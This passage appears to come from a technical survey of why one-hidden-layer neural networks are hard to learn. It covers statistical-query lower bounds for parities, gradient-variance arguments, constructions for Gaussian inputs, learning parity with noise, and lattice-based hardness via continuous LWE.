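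*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) credits this split to Bshouty and Feldman. It shows that correlational queries are as powerful as general ones when the input distribution is fixed, but weaker in the distribution-free setting, where only general queries are enough to learn halfspaces. The split also requires binary labels. With real-valued labels, a learner can ask for the average of y²·g(x), which is not a correlational query.

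Gradient descent on the squared loss uses only correlational queries, even for real-valued labels. If the network with weights w outputs p(x), its loss is the average of ½(p(x) − y)², and the derivative with respect to one weight wⱼ is

E[p(x)·∂p(x)/∂wⱼ] − E[y·∂p(x)/∂wⱼ],

where E means the average over inputs. The first term is the same whatever the labels are. The second is a correlational query with g(x) = ∂p(x)/∂wⱼ, up to a rescaling that keeps g between −1 and 1. For a hidden ReLU with output weight λ, the derivative with respect to the weight on input xⱼ is λxⱼ when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. The labels therefore affect the update of this weight only through the average of λ·y·xⱼ over the inputs that activate the unit, with all other inputs counted as 0.

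Each step of gradient descent uses one such query per weight, so training a network with a million weights for 100,000 steps uses 10¹¹ queries. This applies when each step uses the average gradient over the whole distribution. Whether it also applies to training on small random batches depends on the batch size and the numerical precision.

Many other methods work with averages too. Feldman (2016), in *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity*, names convex optimisation as the most notable example.

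### Counting the parities that a query can detect

Suppose each input x is n uniformly random bits. For each subset S of the positions, let χ_S(x) be +1 if x has an even number of 1s at the positions in S, and −1 if it has an odd number. The learner has to find which of the 2ⁿ subsets produces the labels.

Any two different parities have correlation zero. In the product χ_S(x)·χ_T(x), bits that belong to both subsets cancel, so the product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of them. For S = {1, 2} and T = {2, 3}, the product is the parity of bits 1 and 3. If S and T differ, at least one bit remains, and flipping it changes the sign of the product. The product is therefore +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half.

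Since there are 2ⁿ inputs, the functions on them form a space of 2ⁿ dimensions, and the 2ⁿ parities are an orthonormal basis for it. Any function g is a sum of terms c_S·χ_S(x), where c_S is the correlation of g with χ_S. If we square this sum and average over x, the products of different parities vanish, which leaves

Σ c_S² = E[g(x)²] ≤ 1,

because g lies between −1 and 1. The equality is Parseval's theorem.

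c_S is also the exact answer to the correlational query g when the hidden subset is S. The squares of the exact answers over all 2ⁿ possible targets therefore add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² targets have an exact answer larger than τ in absolute value. For every other target, 0 is a valid answer.

Suppose the learner receives 0 in answer to every query. Each query rules out at most 1/τ² subsets, so the learner needs about 2ⁿτ² queries before only one subset is left. Adapting queries to earlier answers doesn't help, because a learner that always receives 0 could have worked out all its queries in advance. General statistical queries don't help either, because the part of the query that doesn't depend on the label has the same average for every target.

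With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, so the learner needs about 10²⁴ queries. At a billion queries per second, that would take about 40 million years.

Weak learning is no easier. A hypothesis that is right on 55% of inputs has correlation 0.1 with the target, and by Parseval's theorem no hypothesis can correlate that strongly with more than 100 parities. If the hidden subset is random, a learner that makes a million queries with these values of n and τ has less than a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of reaching 55% accuracy.

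A hidden parity remains hard to find even when the oracle isn't free to choose the unhelpful answer 0. Reyzin describes a version of the model, due to Yang, in which the learner receives actual averages over fresh random samples. The learner still needs a total number of examples at least proportional to 2ⁿ.

The hardness depends on the tolerance, because with exact averages, n queries would be enough to find the hidden subset. Let g be 1 on the input whose only 1 is in position i, and 0 on all other inputs. The average of y·g(x) is then −2⁻ⁿ if i is in the hidden subset and +2⁻ⁿ if it isn't. But with 100 bits, a learner would have to draw about 10³⁰ random examples to see that input once.

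The argument limits how many queries the learner makes but not how much it computes between them. It would therefore hold even if P equalled NP, unlike the cryptographic results.

### The statistical query dimension

Blum, Furst and colleagues extended this reasoning from parities to any class in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (1994). Their *SQ dimension* measures how many nearly uncorrelated functions a class contains. It is now usually defined as the largest d for which the class has d functions whose pairwise correlations are all between −1/d and 1/d, though the original threshold was 1/d³. The dimension depends on the input distribution, and for parities on uniform bits it is 2ⁿ.

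Parseval's theorem no longer applies directly, but *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* (2009) has a short replacement. Suppose a query g has correlation at least τ with r of the d functions. Its correlation with their sum is then at least rτ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed the root-mean-square size of the sum. The mean square is at most r + r²/d, with r coming from the squares of the functions and at most r²/d from the products of different ones. So r²τ² ≤ r + r²/d, which gives

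r ≤ 1/(τ² − 1/d)

when τ² > 1/d. The same limit applies to functions with correlation −τ or below. If the learner always receives the answer 0, it therefore needs about (dτ² − 1)/2 queries. A class with SQ dimension one billion takes about 500 queries at tolerance 0.001.

Blum and colleagues also proved a converse, that a class with polynomial SQ dimension can be weakly learned with polynomially many queries. The learner takes a largest possible set of nearly uncorrelated functions from the class and queries the target's correlation with each. At least one correlation must be noticeable, since otherwise adding the target would give a larger such set. The function with that correlation, or its negation, is a weak hypothesis.

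The learner in this proof has the set of functions built in, and finding such a set may take a long time. Apart from that preparation, a class that is weakly learnable from few queries is also weakly learnable in little time. This does not hold for learning from examples, because a few examples can determine a pseudorandom function that no efficient algorithm can find.

The SQ dimension gives an unconditional lower bound on the queries needed to learn the DNF formulas of the previous section, which are ORs of ANDs. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of 1,000 input bits, and the parity of each choice is a DNF formula with 512 terms, one for each pattern with an odd number of 1s. At tolerance 0.001, a learner therefore needs at least about 10¹⁷ queries to learn formulas of this size on uniformly random bits.

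Because polynomial-size DNF formulas can express parities of log n bits, their SQ dimension grows faster than any polynomial. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's result rules out every efficient algorithm, but it assumes that random K-SAT is hard to refute. Blum and colleagues' result needs no such assumption, and it rules out methods such as ID3, a standard algorithm for building decision trees, and any variant that uses the data only through averages.

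The bound is weak if the learner knows that the hidden subset is very small. For example, 100 bits have only 161,700 subsets of size three, so a learner can query the correlation between the label and the parity of each subset.

### A small network for every parity

A network with one hidden layer can compute any parity. Let s be the number of 1s among the bits in the hidden subset, which is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights 0 and 1. The parity is +1 at s = 0, −1 at s = 1, +1 at s = 2, and so on. The zigzag line through these points is a sum of ReLUs, one for each change of slope:

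1 − 2·max(0, s) + 4·max(0, s − 1) − 4·max(0, s − 2) + 4·max(0, s − 3) − …

At s = 3, for example, this gives 1 − 6 + 8 − 4 = −1. The parity of a subset of k bits takes k hidden units, so n units are enough for any parity of n bits.

The class of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with n units therefore contains all 2ⁿ parities, and any SQ algorithm that learned the class would learn them too. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to conclude that gradient descent can't learn standard networks in polynomially many steps.

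These networks are much simpler than those in the cryptographic proofs. Their inputs are uniformly random bits, with no appended products or encoded positions, and their weights are small integers. The bound limits only what a learner can discover from averages, and a learner that already knew the hidden subset could write the network down immediately.

Making the trained network larger or deeper doesn't help, because the counting argument allows any function g as a query, including a derivative computed from any architecture.

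### How little the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, expressed the same limit directly in terms of gradients. Take a family H of possible targets that are uncorrelated with each other and have mean square at most 1. Fix the network's current weights, and let G² bound the average squared length of the vector of derivatives of its output. If the target is a random member of H, the gradient of the loss varies from target to target with variance at most

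G²/|H|.

For the squared loss, the proof follows from the derivative above. The first term is the same for every target, so only the correlations between the target h and the derivatives ∂p/∂wⱼ can vary. For each weight, the squares of these correlations sum over the family to at most the mean square of ∂p/∂wⱼ. Their average is therefore at most that mean square divided by |H|, and summing over all weights gives the bound. A similar split works for the hinge loss.

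Kearns's original proof for parities also bounded a variance. For queries with values 0 and 1, he showed that the variance of the exact answer over a random choice of the hidden subset is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺².

For parities of 100 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset typically has size at most G/2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵ G. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. If the rest of the gradient has size near G, rounding will erase the only part that carries information about the target.

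For 30 bits, the informative part is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ G, which a computer can represent. But an average over m examples has a random error of about G/√m, so it takes about a billion examples to shrink the error to the size of the informative part.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this by training networks on the parity of a random subset of d uniformly random bits. The networks had one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, more than enough to compute any of these parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d increased, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing in a reasonable time.

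The choice of subset has to be random for the problem to be hard. If the target is always the parity of all the bits, the family has only one member and the bound does not imply that learning is hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn this parity.

In another experiment, each input was a series of k small pictures, each showing a line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. Networks that were trained on only this label learned slowly, and for larger k they made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that were also given the slope of each line during training did much better in 2,500 steps.

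The extra labels help because they give a stronger signal early in training, when the network's guesses are only weakly correlated with the true slopes. If its guess about each of k independent pictures has correlation c with the true slope, the product of the guesses has correlation cᵏ with the final label. With c = 0.1 and five pictures, that product has a correlation of only 0.00001 with the final label, while each guess has a correlation of 0.1 with its slope label.

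The variance bound concerns the exact gradient at fixed weights. As *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out, this alone does not prove that stochastic gradient descent cannot learn parities. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* concludes that training fails by also assuming that the learner's gradients come with a very small arbitrary error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also quote a similar variance bound for periodic functions on smooth input distributions such as the Gaussian.

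### Gaussian elimination and noisy labels

Parities are easy for algorithms that use individual examples. Write sᵢ = 1 if position i is in the hidden subset and sᵢ = 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknowns. With three bits, suppose the input 110 has an odd parity, 011 has an odd parity, and 111 has an even one:

- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

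Adding the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the hidden subset is {1, 3}.

This is Gaussian elimination, which takes about n³ steps for n unknowns. Few examples are needed, because a wrong subset agrees with each random example only half the time. With 100 bits and 110 examples, the chance that any wrong subset fits them all is less than 2¹⁰⁰/2¹¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A computer finds the right subset in a fraction of a second, whereas the SQ bound for the same problem was 10²⁴ queries.

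Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025) show a similar gap in *LLM-ERM*. They trained transformers by stochastic gradient descent on the parity of ten randomly chosen bits, and the transformers did not generalise even with 100,000 examples. They then had a pretrained language model propose short programs and checked each one against the data, which typically recovered the exact rule from 200 examples. In one run, the language model began with simple heuristics, turned to linear algebra modulo 2, and identified the right ten positions. On a target built from the cryptographic hash function SHA-256, both methods stayed near chance.

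Elimination depends on every label being correct. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the sum of t equations is correct with probability 1/2 + 0.8ᵗ/2, because each equation shrinks the correlation by a factor of 0.8. Solving for one unknown out of 100 typically means adding about 50 of the original equations, so the result is right only about 50.0007% of the time.

The learner could instead pick 100 examples, solve the equations, test the answer on fresh data and start again if it fails. All 100 labels are correct about once in 38,000 attempts, so this is still practical. But with 1,000 bits, all the labels are correct only about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts.

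Finding a hidden parity from such data is called *learning parity with noise* (LPN). In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman give the best-known improvement on exhaustive search, an algorithm that takes time 2^O(n/log n), only slightly less than exponential. It collects a very large number of examples so that it can isolate each unknown by adding up only a small fraction of them.

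Every class that is learnable from statistical queries is learnable with noise, but Kearns's work left unclear whether the reverse also held. Even this small improvement shows that it does not. One counterexample is the class of parities of the first k = log n · log log n bits. There are 2ᵏ = n^(log log n) of these, more than any polynomial, so no efficient SQ algorithm learns them. But log k is roughly log log n, so k/log k is roughly log n, and the new algorithm runs in time 2^O(log n), which is polynomial in n.

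Reyzin reports that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm exists for parities of all n bits, and cryptographers have proposed public-key systems based on variants of the problem. LPN is closely related to learning with errors, with 2 in place of the larger modulus q and wrong bits in place of small numerical errors.

If learning parity with noise (LPN) is as hard as people think, no efficient algorithm can learn one-hidden-layer networks with n ReLUs from uniform input bits and noisy labels. This includes improper learners, which can output any kind of predictor, because a predictor that is right on well over three quarters of inputs reveals the hidden subset. To test whether position i is in the subset, the learner picks random inputs and checks whether flipping bit i usually changes the prediction. Without noise, this argument doesn't show hardness, because Gaussian elimination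 finds the subset efficiently.

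## Are one-hidden-layer networks still hard for gradient methods when the inputs are Gaussian?

The statistical-query bound for parities applies to inputs made of bits. Flipping one bit of the hidden subset reverses the label, so the label of one input cannot be used to predict the labels of its neighbours. Continuous inputs might remove this difficulty, because a small change in a network's input then causes only a small change in its output. The standard test case is the Gaussian distribution, in which the n coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. It has no preferred direction, and whoever constructs the hard problem cannot adjust it to make learning harder.

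Parities don't carry over easily to Gaussian inputs. Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* that a continuous function can only approximate a parity, which makes the bound on the tolerance much worse. The proofs for these inputs therefore use other families of nearly uncorrelated functions.

### Periodic functions of a hidden projection

In *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, Shamir (2016) studied targets of the form ψ(w\*·x), where w\*·x is a sum of the inputs weighted by a hidden vector w\*, and ψ is a function with period 1. The target oscillates faster if w\* is longer. If ψ is a zigzag, a network with one hidden layer can compute it on any bounded range with about two ReLUs per period. For example, when w\* has length 10, w\*·x has a standard deviation of 10. It lies between −50 and 50 for all but about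 one input in 1.7 million, so about 200 ReLUs are enough.

The calculation is simplest when ψ is a cosine. For any two vectors u and v,

E[cos(2πu·x)·cos(2πv·x)] = ½e^(−2π²|u−v|²) + ½e^(−2π²|u+v|²).

If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, both squared distances are 2 and the correlation is e^(−4π²), or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so cosines along them form a huge family of nearly uncorrelated functions. As with parities, no single query can correlate noticeably with more than a few of them.

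Shamir proves this for all periodic functions by splitting functions into waves with different frequency vectors. After weighting by the square root of the input density, the waves in the target all have frequencies close to whole multiples of w\*. The function g in a query may contain waves of any frequency, but the sum of their squared amplitudes is bounded. For most of the possible vectors w\*, the waves in g with frequencies near w\* can contribute only a little to that sum, so if the direction of w\* is random, those waves almost certainly have small amplitudes.

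The gradient of the squared loss depends on the target only through such correlations. Suppose w\* has length 2r and a random direction, and let G² again bound the average squared length of the vector of derivatives of the trained network's output. For Gaussian inputs, the gradient at any fixed weights then varies from target to target with variance at most

G²·e^(−Ω(min{n, r²})),

where Ω(…) means a quantity at least proportional to the one in brackets. The bound holds for any architecture that the learner trains, and similar bounds hold for mixtures of Gaussians and other smooth distributions.

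To apply this to training, Shamir assumes that each gradient comes with an arbitrary error ε, about as large as the cube root of the variance bound. After T steps, the learner's output is the same for all but a fraction Tε of the possible directions. With ε = 10⁻⁹ and a million steps, the output could differ for only one direction in 1,000.

The loss in this problem has no misleading local minima. If the learner fits cos(2πw·x) to the cosine target, the loss at any w that isn't close to 0 is almost exactly

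1 − e^(−2π²|w−w\*|²) − e^(−2π²|w+w\*|²).

The loss is 0 at w\*, but 0.993 at a distance of 0.5, and at a distance of 1 it differs from 1 by only 3 × 10⁻⁹. Shamir plots this loss in two dimensions for w\* = (2, 2). The only critical points are a maximum at the origin and the two correct solutions, w\* and −w\*, and almost everything else is a plateau. A learner could search the plane for the two solutions, but in 100 dimensions a random starting point will almost never be near either of them.

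### A benign target is not enough either

Shamir also considered the opposite case, in which the target is fixed and the input distribution can be anything. The target is a sum of ReLUs, clipped to [0, 1]. The number of weight vectors grows with n, and they can be any linearly independent vectors that are not too long, including random ones.

No fixed target is hard for every algorithm, so Shamir considers only *linearly invariant* algorithms, whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs are multiplied by an invertible matrix. Gradient descent has this property if the learner first *whitens* the data, a common preprocessing step that makes the input coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance.

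Suppose such an algorithm can learn the network with weight vectors w₁, …, wₖ on every input distribution. For any other independent vectors v₁, …, vₖ, there is an invertible matrix M such that vᵢ·x = wᵢ·(Mx) for every i. The network with weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ therefore gives x the same label as the first network gives Mx. By assumption, the algorithm can learn from the inputs Mx, and because it is invariant, it makes the same predictions when given the inputs x instead. So it can learn every network of this form on every distribution.

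But these networks include the negations of intersections of halfspaces. With integer weights, each ReLU outputs 0 if the input lies in its halfspace and at least 1 otherwise, so the clipped sum is 0 exactly when the input lies in all the halfspaces. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz showed that learning such intersections is hard if random K-SAT is hard to refute. Under that assumption, every efficient linearly invariant algorithm fails on the fixed target for some input distribution.

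Shamir concludes that explaining why training works requires assumptions about both the inputs and the target. Two results support this conclusion. The result for periodic functions needs no unproven assumption but covers only gradient methods. The result for fixed targets depends on an unproven assumption, and its hard input distributions may be as artificial as those in the cryptographic proofs.

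### Waves over a hidden subset of coordinates

Song and colleagues proved a bound for more general statistical queries, so it also covers losses other than the squared loss. Their targets sum the coordinates in a hidden subset S, which contains half the coordinates, and apply a wave with period 4/s to the sum. Here s is the steepness of the hidden units, which can be ReLUs or sigmoids (smooth versions of threshold units). About s√n units are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. The input coordinates are independent and have variance 1. Their common distribution can be any *log-concave* distribution, meaning one whose density has a concave logarithm, such as a Gaussian or uniform distribution.

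Two such waves are nearly uncorrelated when their subsets S and T overlap only partly. Once the values of the shared coordinates are fixed, the remaining sums over S and T are independent. Each has a number of terms proportional to n, so it spreads over many periods of the wave when s√n is large. The average of each wave is then almost the same whatever the shared coordinates are, so the correlation is at most of order 1/(s²n). There are exponentially many subsets that differ enough from each other for this argument to work.

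Under the theorem, a learner needs 2^Ω(n)/(λs²) queries to do noticeably better than the best constant guess. Here λ limits how sharply a query may change with the label, and the error in each answer may be as large as that of an average over about s²n random examples. The theorem doesn't cover a learner that averages over many more examples. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) criticize the result in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* because it can't rule out gradient descent with large batches.

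Song and colleagues also trained networks on these targets, with 50, 100 or 200 input coordinates and 50,000 training examples. The networks had one, two or four hidden layers, each with between 4n and 8n units. For each target, they tried several learning rates and batch sizes and reported the best error on 1,000 test examples. The error jumped when s√n reached about 5, and beyond that the trained networks did no better than a constant. (The abstract describes a jump in training error, but the published curves show test error.)

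A shortage of data doesn't explain the failure, since by the counting formula about 14,000 examples are enough to determine a hidden subset of 200 coordinates to within 1% error. The threshold fits the idea behind the proof. If the subset contains half of the coordinates and the inputs are Gaussian, the hidden sum has a standard deviation of about 0.7√n, and at s√n = 5 the period is 0.8√n. Training therefore failed at about the point where the sum began to spread over more than one period. But these targets seem to be harder in practice than the theorem proves, because s²n is only 25 at that point and the theorem guarantees little about the batches of 64 to 256 examples that Song and colleagues used.

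### Cancellation between signed units

Two papers from 2020 removed the restriction to small batches. Both use networks of ordinary ReLUs without biases, and choose the positive and negative output weights so that everything a simple query could detect cancels out.

Goel and colleagues choose a hidden set S of k coordinates and create one hidden unit for each of the 2ᵏ patterns of plus and minus signs on S. A unit adds up the coordinates in S with the signs in its pattern, divides by √k, and applies the activation. Its output weight is +1 if the pattern has an even number of minus signs and −1 otherwise. For k = 2, the four ReLUs combine into

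(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2.

This equals √2 times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, with a plus sign if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and a minus sign otherwise. It is a continuous version of the parity of two signs.

Reversing the sign of one coordinate in S swaps every unit with one of opposite output weight, so the network's output changes sign. If T is a different set of the same size, some coordinate belongs to S but not to T. Reversing that coordinate changes the sign of the output of the network for S but leaves the output of the network for T unchanged. Gaussian inputs are equally likely before and after the reversal, so the correlation between the two networks is zero.

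With 1,000 coordinates and k = 10, the networks have 1,024 hidden units, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible hidden sets. After rescaling the outputs to have mean square 1, the counting argument for parities applies unchanged, so a learner needs more than 10¹⁷ correlational queries at tolerance 0.001. In general, a network with m hidden units has k = log₂ m, and Goel and colleagues prove a lower bound of n^Ω(log m) queries, even when the tolerance is as small as n^(−Ω(log m)). The bound holds even with noise-free labels, and also for sigmoid units. It applies to gradient descent on the squared loss for any network of polynomial size.

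Most of the proof shows that the cancellation isn't complete. If the networks computed functions very close to zero, a learner could get a small error by always answering 0.

The construction by Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, needs far fewer units. It hides a plane instead of a set of coordinates. The weight vectors of 2k ReLUs point in evenly spaced directions around a circle in this plane, and their output weights alternate between +1 and −1. For k = 4, ReLUs that point in opposite directions combine into absolute values. If x and y are the coordinates in the plane, the network computes

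F = |x| + |y| − |x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2.

A correlational learner can try to detect such a function by averaging its output times a polynomial in the inputs. These averages are called *moments*, and all moments of F of degree below 4 are zero. For example, when the polynomial is x², the averages for the four terms are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1½ : 1½. F adds the first two terms and subtracts the last two, so the averages cancel: 2 + 1 − 1½ − 1½ = 0.

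The reason is symmetry. A rotation by the angle π/k moves every unit to the position of its neighbour, which has the opposite output weight, so F turns into −F. As a function of the angle θ around the circle, F is a sum of waves of the form cos(jθ) and sin(jθ). Only waves with j = k, 3k, 5k and so on change sign under this rotation, so F contains no others. A polynomial of degree less than k contains only waves with j < k, and waves with different j are uncorrelated. (For ReLUs, k has to be even, because for odd k above 1 the units cancel completely.)

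Two copies of F in different planes are almost uncorrelated if the planes are nearly perpendicular. The overlap of two planes is the greatest length that a unit vector in one plane can have after projection onto the other. The correlation between the degree-j parts of the two copies is at most proportional to the overlap to the power j. F has no parts of degree below k, so if the copies have mean square 1, their total correlation is at most the overlap to the power k.

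In 100,000 dimensions, for example, there are more than 10²⁰ planes with pairwise overlaps of at most 0.05. With 16 ReLUs, k is 8, and the correlations are at most 0.05⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. At tolerance 0.00001, each query rules out at most about 3 × 10¹⁰ planes, by the counting formula for nearly uncorrelated functions. The learner therefore needs about three billion queries, and estimating the answer to each takes about ten billion examples.

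Diakonikolas and colleagues show that learning a network with k hidden units to a small constant error takes either 2^(n^Ω(1)) correlational queries or at least one query with a tolerance of n^(−Ω(k)). If k grows with n, however slowly, this tolerance eventually becomes smaller than any inverse polynomial. If k is fixed, the bound is only polynomial, with an exponent that grows in proportion to k. The exponent in Goel and colleagues' bound grows only with the logarithm of k.

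| Source | What is hidden | Hidden units | Inputs | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir | a direction | in proportion to r, for a zigzag | Gaussian and other smooth distributions | gradient variance at most G²·e^(−Ω(min{n, r²})) for Gaussians |
| Song and colleagues | half of the coordinates | about s√n, up to a logarithm | independent, log-concave | 2^Ω(n)/(λs²) queries, with the error of about s²n examples |
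| Goel and colleagues | log₂ m coordinates | m | Gaussian | n^Ω(log m) queries at tolerance n^(−Ω(log m)) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | a plane | 2k | Gaussian | 2^(n^Ω(1)) queries, or tolerance n^(−Ω(k)) |

Both cancellation arguments need negative output weights. If all the output weights are positive, the units' contributions to the degree-2 moments add up instead of cancelling. Diakonikolas and colleagues use those moments to learn narrow networks of this kind efficiently.

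### Queries that use the square of the label

With real-valued labels, the two cancellation bounds cover only correlational queries, and other statistical queries can be more powerful. Goel and colleagues give the example of Hermite polynomials of degree d in n variables. There are about nᵈ of them, and they are uncorrelated with each other on Gaussian inputs, so they are hard for correlational learners. Yet Andoni and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that learns them with other statistical queries.

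The simplest polynomials of this kind are products of hidden coordinates. If the label is y = x₁x₂x₃, the average of y²·xᵢ² is 3 when i is 1, 2 or 3, and 1 for every other i. A learner can therefore find the hidden coordinates with n queries, though very large values must be capped for technical reasons.

The same query also works on the ReLU networks that Goel and colleagues constructed. Because these networks have no biases, doubling the input doubles the output. So y² is equal to ρ², the squared length of the hidden part of the input, times a function of its direction. For Gaussian inputs, length and direction are independent, the average of ρ² is k, and the average of ρ⁴ is k(k + 2). The average of y²·ρ² is therefore k + 2 times the average of y². By symmetry, the k hidden coordinates contribute equally to it, which gives

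E[y²·xᵢ²] = (1 + 2/k)·E[y²] if i is in S, and E[y²·xᵢ²] = E[y²] otherwise.

For k = 10, the average is 20% larger for hidden coordinates than for the rest. A thousand queries are therefore enough to find the hidden set, which would take more than 10¹⁷ correlational queries at tolerance 0.001. The number of examples needed is polynomial in n and m. For the hidden plane of Diakonikolas and colleagues, the average of y²·(v·x)² is twice E[y²] if v is a unit vector in the plane, and E[y²] if v is a unit vector perpendicular to it. A standard eigenvector computation then finds the plane.

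So these networks are hard for correlational learners but easy for a learner that squares the labels. Gradient descent on the squared loss never computes an average involving squared labels. The gradient of a loss such as (p(x) − y)⁴ does contain y² terms, so the bounds don't apply to it, but gradient descent on that loss may still fail.

Squaring labels that are all +1 or −1 gives no information, and Goel and colleagues use this to prove a bound for all statistical queries. They pass the network's output through an odd function with values between −1 and 1, such as the hyperbolic tangent, to get a number c(x), then set the label to +1 with probability (1 + c(x))/2 and to −1 otherwise. Any statistical-query algorithm needs n^Ω(log m) queries at tolerance n^(−Ω(log m)) to predict these labels slightly better than a coin flip, where the required advantage shrinks only polynomially in m. Goel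 and colleagues add that using Diakonikolas and colleagues' networks instead would make the bound exponential in the number of units. Unlike the bound for real-valued labels, this one relies on noise in the labels.

*Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* (2022) proves a bound for all statistical queries on a different task, learning the output distribution of a one-hidden-layer network whose inputs are Gaussian noise. The proof uses a network whose output almost exactly matches the low-degree moments of a Gaussian variable. None of these unconditional bounds covers algorithms that work with individual examples, as Gaussian elimination does for parities.

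## How do lattice problems make one-hidden-layer networks hard for every efficient algorithm?

Also ruling out algorithms that use individual examples requires a cryptographic assumption. But the cryptographic proofs described so far for one-hidden-layer networks all use inputs made of bits. For Gaussian inputs, the proof has to start from a cryptographic problem whose samples are already Gaussian.

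### Continuous learning with errors

Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, defined such a problem, a continuous version of learning with errors (LWE). In *continuous LWE* (CLWE) there is a hidden unit vector w with a random direction. Each sample consists of a standard Gaussian vector x in n dimensions and the label

z = γ(w·x) + e modulo 1,

where γ is a fixed number called the frequency and e is Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation β. Reducing a number modulo 1 removes its whole part, so 7.32 becomes 0.32. The problem is to distinguish these samples from pairs in which z is uniformly random and has nothing to do with x.

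Ordinary linear regression would find w if the labels were not reduced modulo 1. Because of the reduction, a label gives the position of x between two neighbouring hyperplanes in a stack of parallel ones, but not which two. For γ = 200, the hyperplanes are 0.005 apart. Since w·x usually lies between −2 and 2, x could plausibly lie in any of about 800 gaps. A guess at w predicts the labels only if it is within a distance of order 1/γ of the true w. The labels alone don't help either, because they are almost uniformly distributed. Even for γ = 1, their density differs from uniform by at most about five parts in a billion.

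CLWE is easier when the frequency γ is low. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that for β = 0.001, fitting a polynomial of degree proportional to γ² solves CLWE in time n^O(γ²), which is polynomial if γ stays constant as n grows. It also derives a nearly matching lower bound, for certain frequencies, from a strong form of the LWE assumption.

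### From worst-case lattices to Gaussian samples

The evidence that CLWE is hard comes from a lattice problem called *GapSVP*. Given a lattice, a length t and a factor α, the task is to decide whether the lattice's shortest nonzero vector is shorter than t or at least αt long, when one of these is guaranteed to be true. A larger α makes the task easier.

Bruna and colleagues proved that if γ ≥ 2√n and γ/β is at most polynomial in n, an efficient algorithm for CLWE gives a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP with α of order n/β. The CLWE algorithm only has to beat guessing by a margin that shrinks polynomially in n. The GapSVP algorithm works on every lattice, so the hardness of CLWE again rests on a worst-case assumption.

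How plausible the assumption is depends on α. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) cites proofs that GapSVP is NP-hard for factors that grow almost as fast as a power of n, but there is no such proof for the polynomial factors that the reduction needs. The LLL algorithm (Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, 1982) runs in polynomial time but reaches only a factor of 2^O(n). Later variants do somewhat better, but none reaches 2^O(nᶜ) in polynomial time for any constant c < 1, according to *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021).

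The reduction is quantum, so even if the CLWE algorithm runs on an ordinary computer, the resulting GapSVP algorithm needs a quantum one. The hardness result therefore requires assuming that GapSVP is hard for quantum computers too. In *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022) removed this requirement by reducing LWE directly to CLWE. Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues, in *Classical hardness of learning with errors*, had already reduced worst-case lattice problems to LWE without quantum computation.

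The toy LWE instance with modulus 17 and secret (3, 5) shows the idea behind a direct reduction. Its first sample has a = (2, 7) and b = 8. Dividing by 17 gives an equation modulo 1, with a = (0.118, 0.412) and b = 0.471. Because the secret's entries are whole numbers, adding whole numbers to the coordinates of a doesn't affect the equation. For example, replacing a with (1.118, −1.588) gives 3 × 1.118 − 5 × 1.588 ≈ −4.59. Modulo 1 this is 0.41, and adding the error of 1/17 gives 0.47, as before.

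If we pick these whole numbers at random with the right probabilities and add a little noise to smooth out the grid of multiples of 1/17, the coordinates become almost exactly Gaussian. Rescaling them to variance 1 and applying a random rotation then produces a CLWE sample. Its frequency γ is the length of the secret times the standard deviation before rescaling. A secret with entries of size about 1 has length about √n, and the standard deviation has to grow slightly faster than √(log n), so γ is a little above √(n log n).

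### From CLWE labels to a periodic neuron

A CLWE label jumps from 1 back to 0 whenever γ(w·x) passes a whole number, and no ReLU network can reproduce these jumps exactly. Song, Zadik and Bruna remove them by applying a continuous function φ with period 1 to each label. The resulting target φ(γ(w·x)), which they call a *periodic neuron*, is the same kind of function Shamir had shown to be hard for gradient methods.

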